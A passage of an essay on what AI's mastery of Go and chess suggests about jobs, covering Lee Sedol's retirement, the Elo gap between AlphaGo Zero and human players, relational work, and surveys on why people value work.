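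Some of the gain may come from copying programs. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes that human moves have matched the choices of a program like AlphaGo Zero far more often since 2017. A player who memorises a program's opening will score well when another program judges the moves, whether or not the player understands them. Even the new moves may be ones that programs already play.

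The improvement also did not bring players close to the machines. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185, while no person has exceeded 3,900. A player rated 3,900 should win about one game in 1,600 against it. The paper nevertheless calls AI a boon to Go, because Lee's defeat made the game better known and players gained excellent teaching tools.

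Lee is the best counterexample to Brin's optimism. He lost to AlphaGo four games to one in 2016 and retired in 2019, aged 36. He told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". AI may not have been his only reason for retiring, as he had also been in a dispute with the Korean Go association. In 2024 he told The New York Times that he could no longer enjoy the game. Ke Jie lost three games to AlphaGo in 2017 and kept playing, though *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

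### Whether games say anything about jobs

Chess spectators pay to watch two people compete, so a program that plays better does not replace the players. Someone who pays an accountant wants a correct tax return and may not care who prepared it. The survival of professional chess is therefore weak evidence that accountants will keep their jobs.

It is better evidence about work that customers value because a person does it. According to Collier (2026) in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Imas calls this the relational sector. It might include nursing, teaching, live music and waiting at tables. As machines make other things cheaper, such work could take a larger share of spending. Suppose $40 of a $100 restaurant dinner pays for human service. If machines cut the other costs from $60 to $4, the dinner costs $44 and service makes up 91% of the bill.

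But the waiter does not necessarily earn more. If millions of former accountants apply for the same jobs, wages could fall even as service takes a larger share of spending. Collier also warns that people may get relational jobs through people they know, which would be hard on anyone without connections.

People want more from work than wages, and Brin's example is stronger on this point. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. About a quarter of workers mainly valued their job for pay and benefits. A third valued the work for its own sake, and others mainly valued the company or the status. Most said they would leave for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it. The offer was hypothetical, and people might choose differently if it were real.

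Amateur chess players already get some of these benefits without pay, from an activity they chose and that machines do far better. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Gabriel, 2026) reviews research on groups including retirees, lottery winners and the unemployed. It finds that wellbeing without work depends partly on whether people left work voluntarily and whether they can get what work gave them from other sources, such as volunteering or hobbies. It also depends on the safety net and the attitudes of those around them. An accountant who chose to retire and took up chess may be happier than one who lost a job to AI, even if they have the same income and belong to the same chess club.
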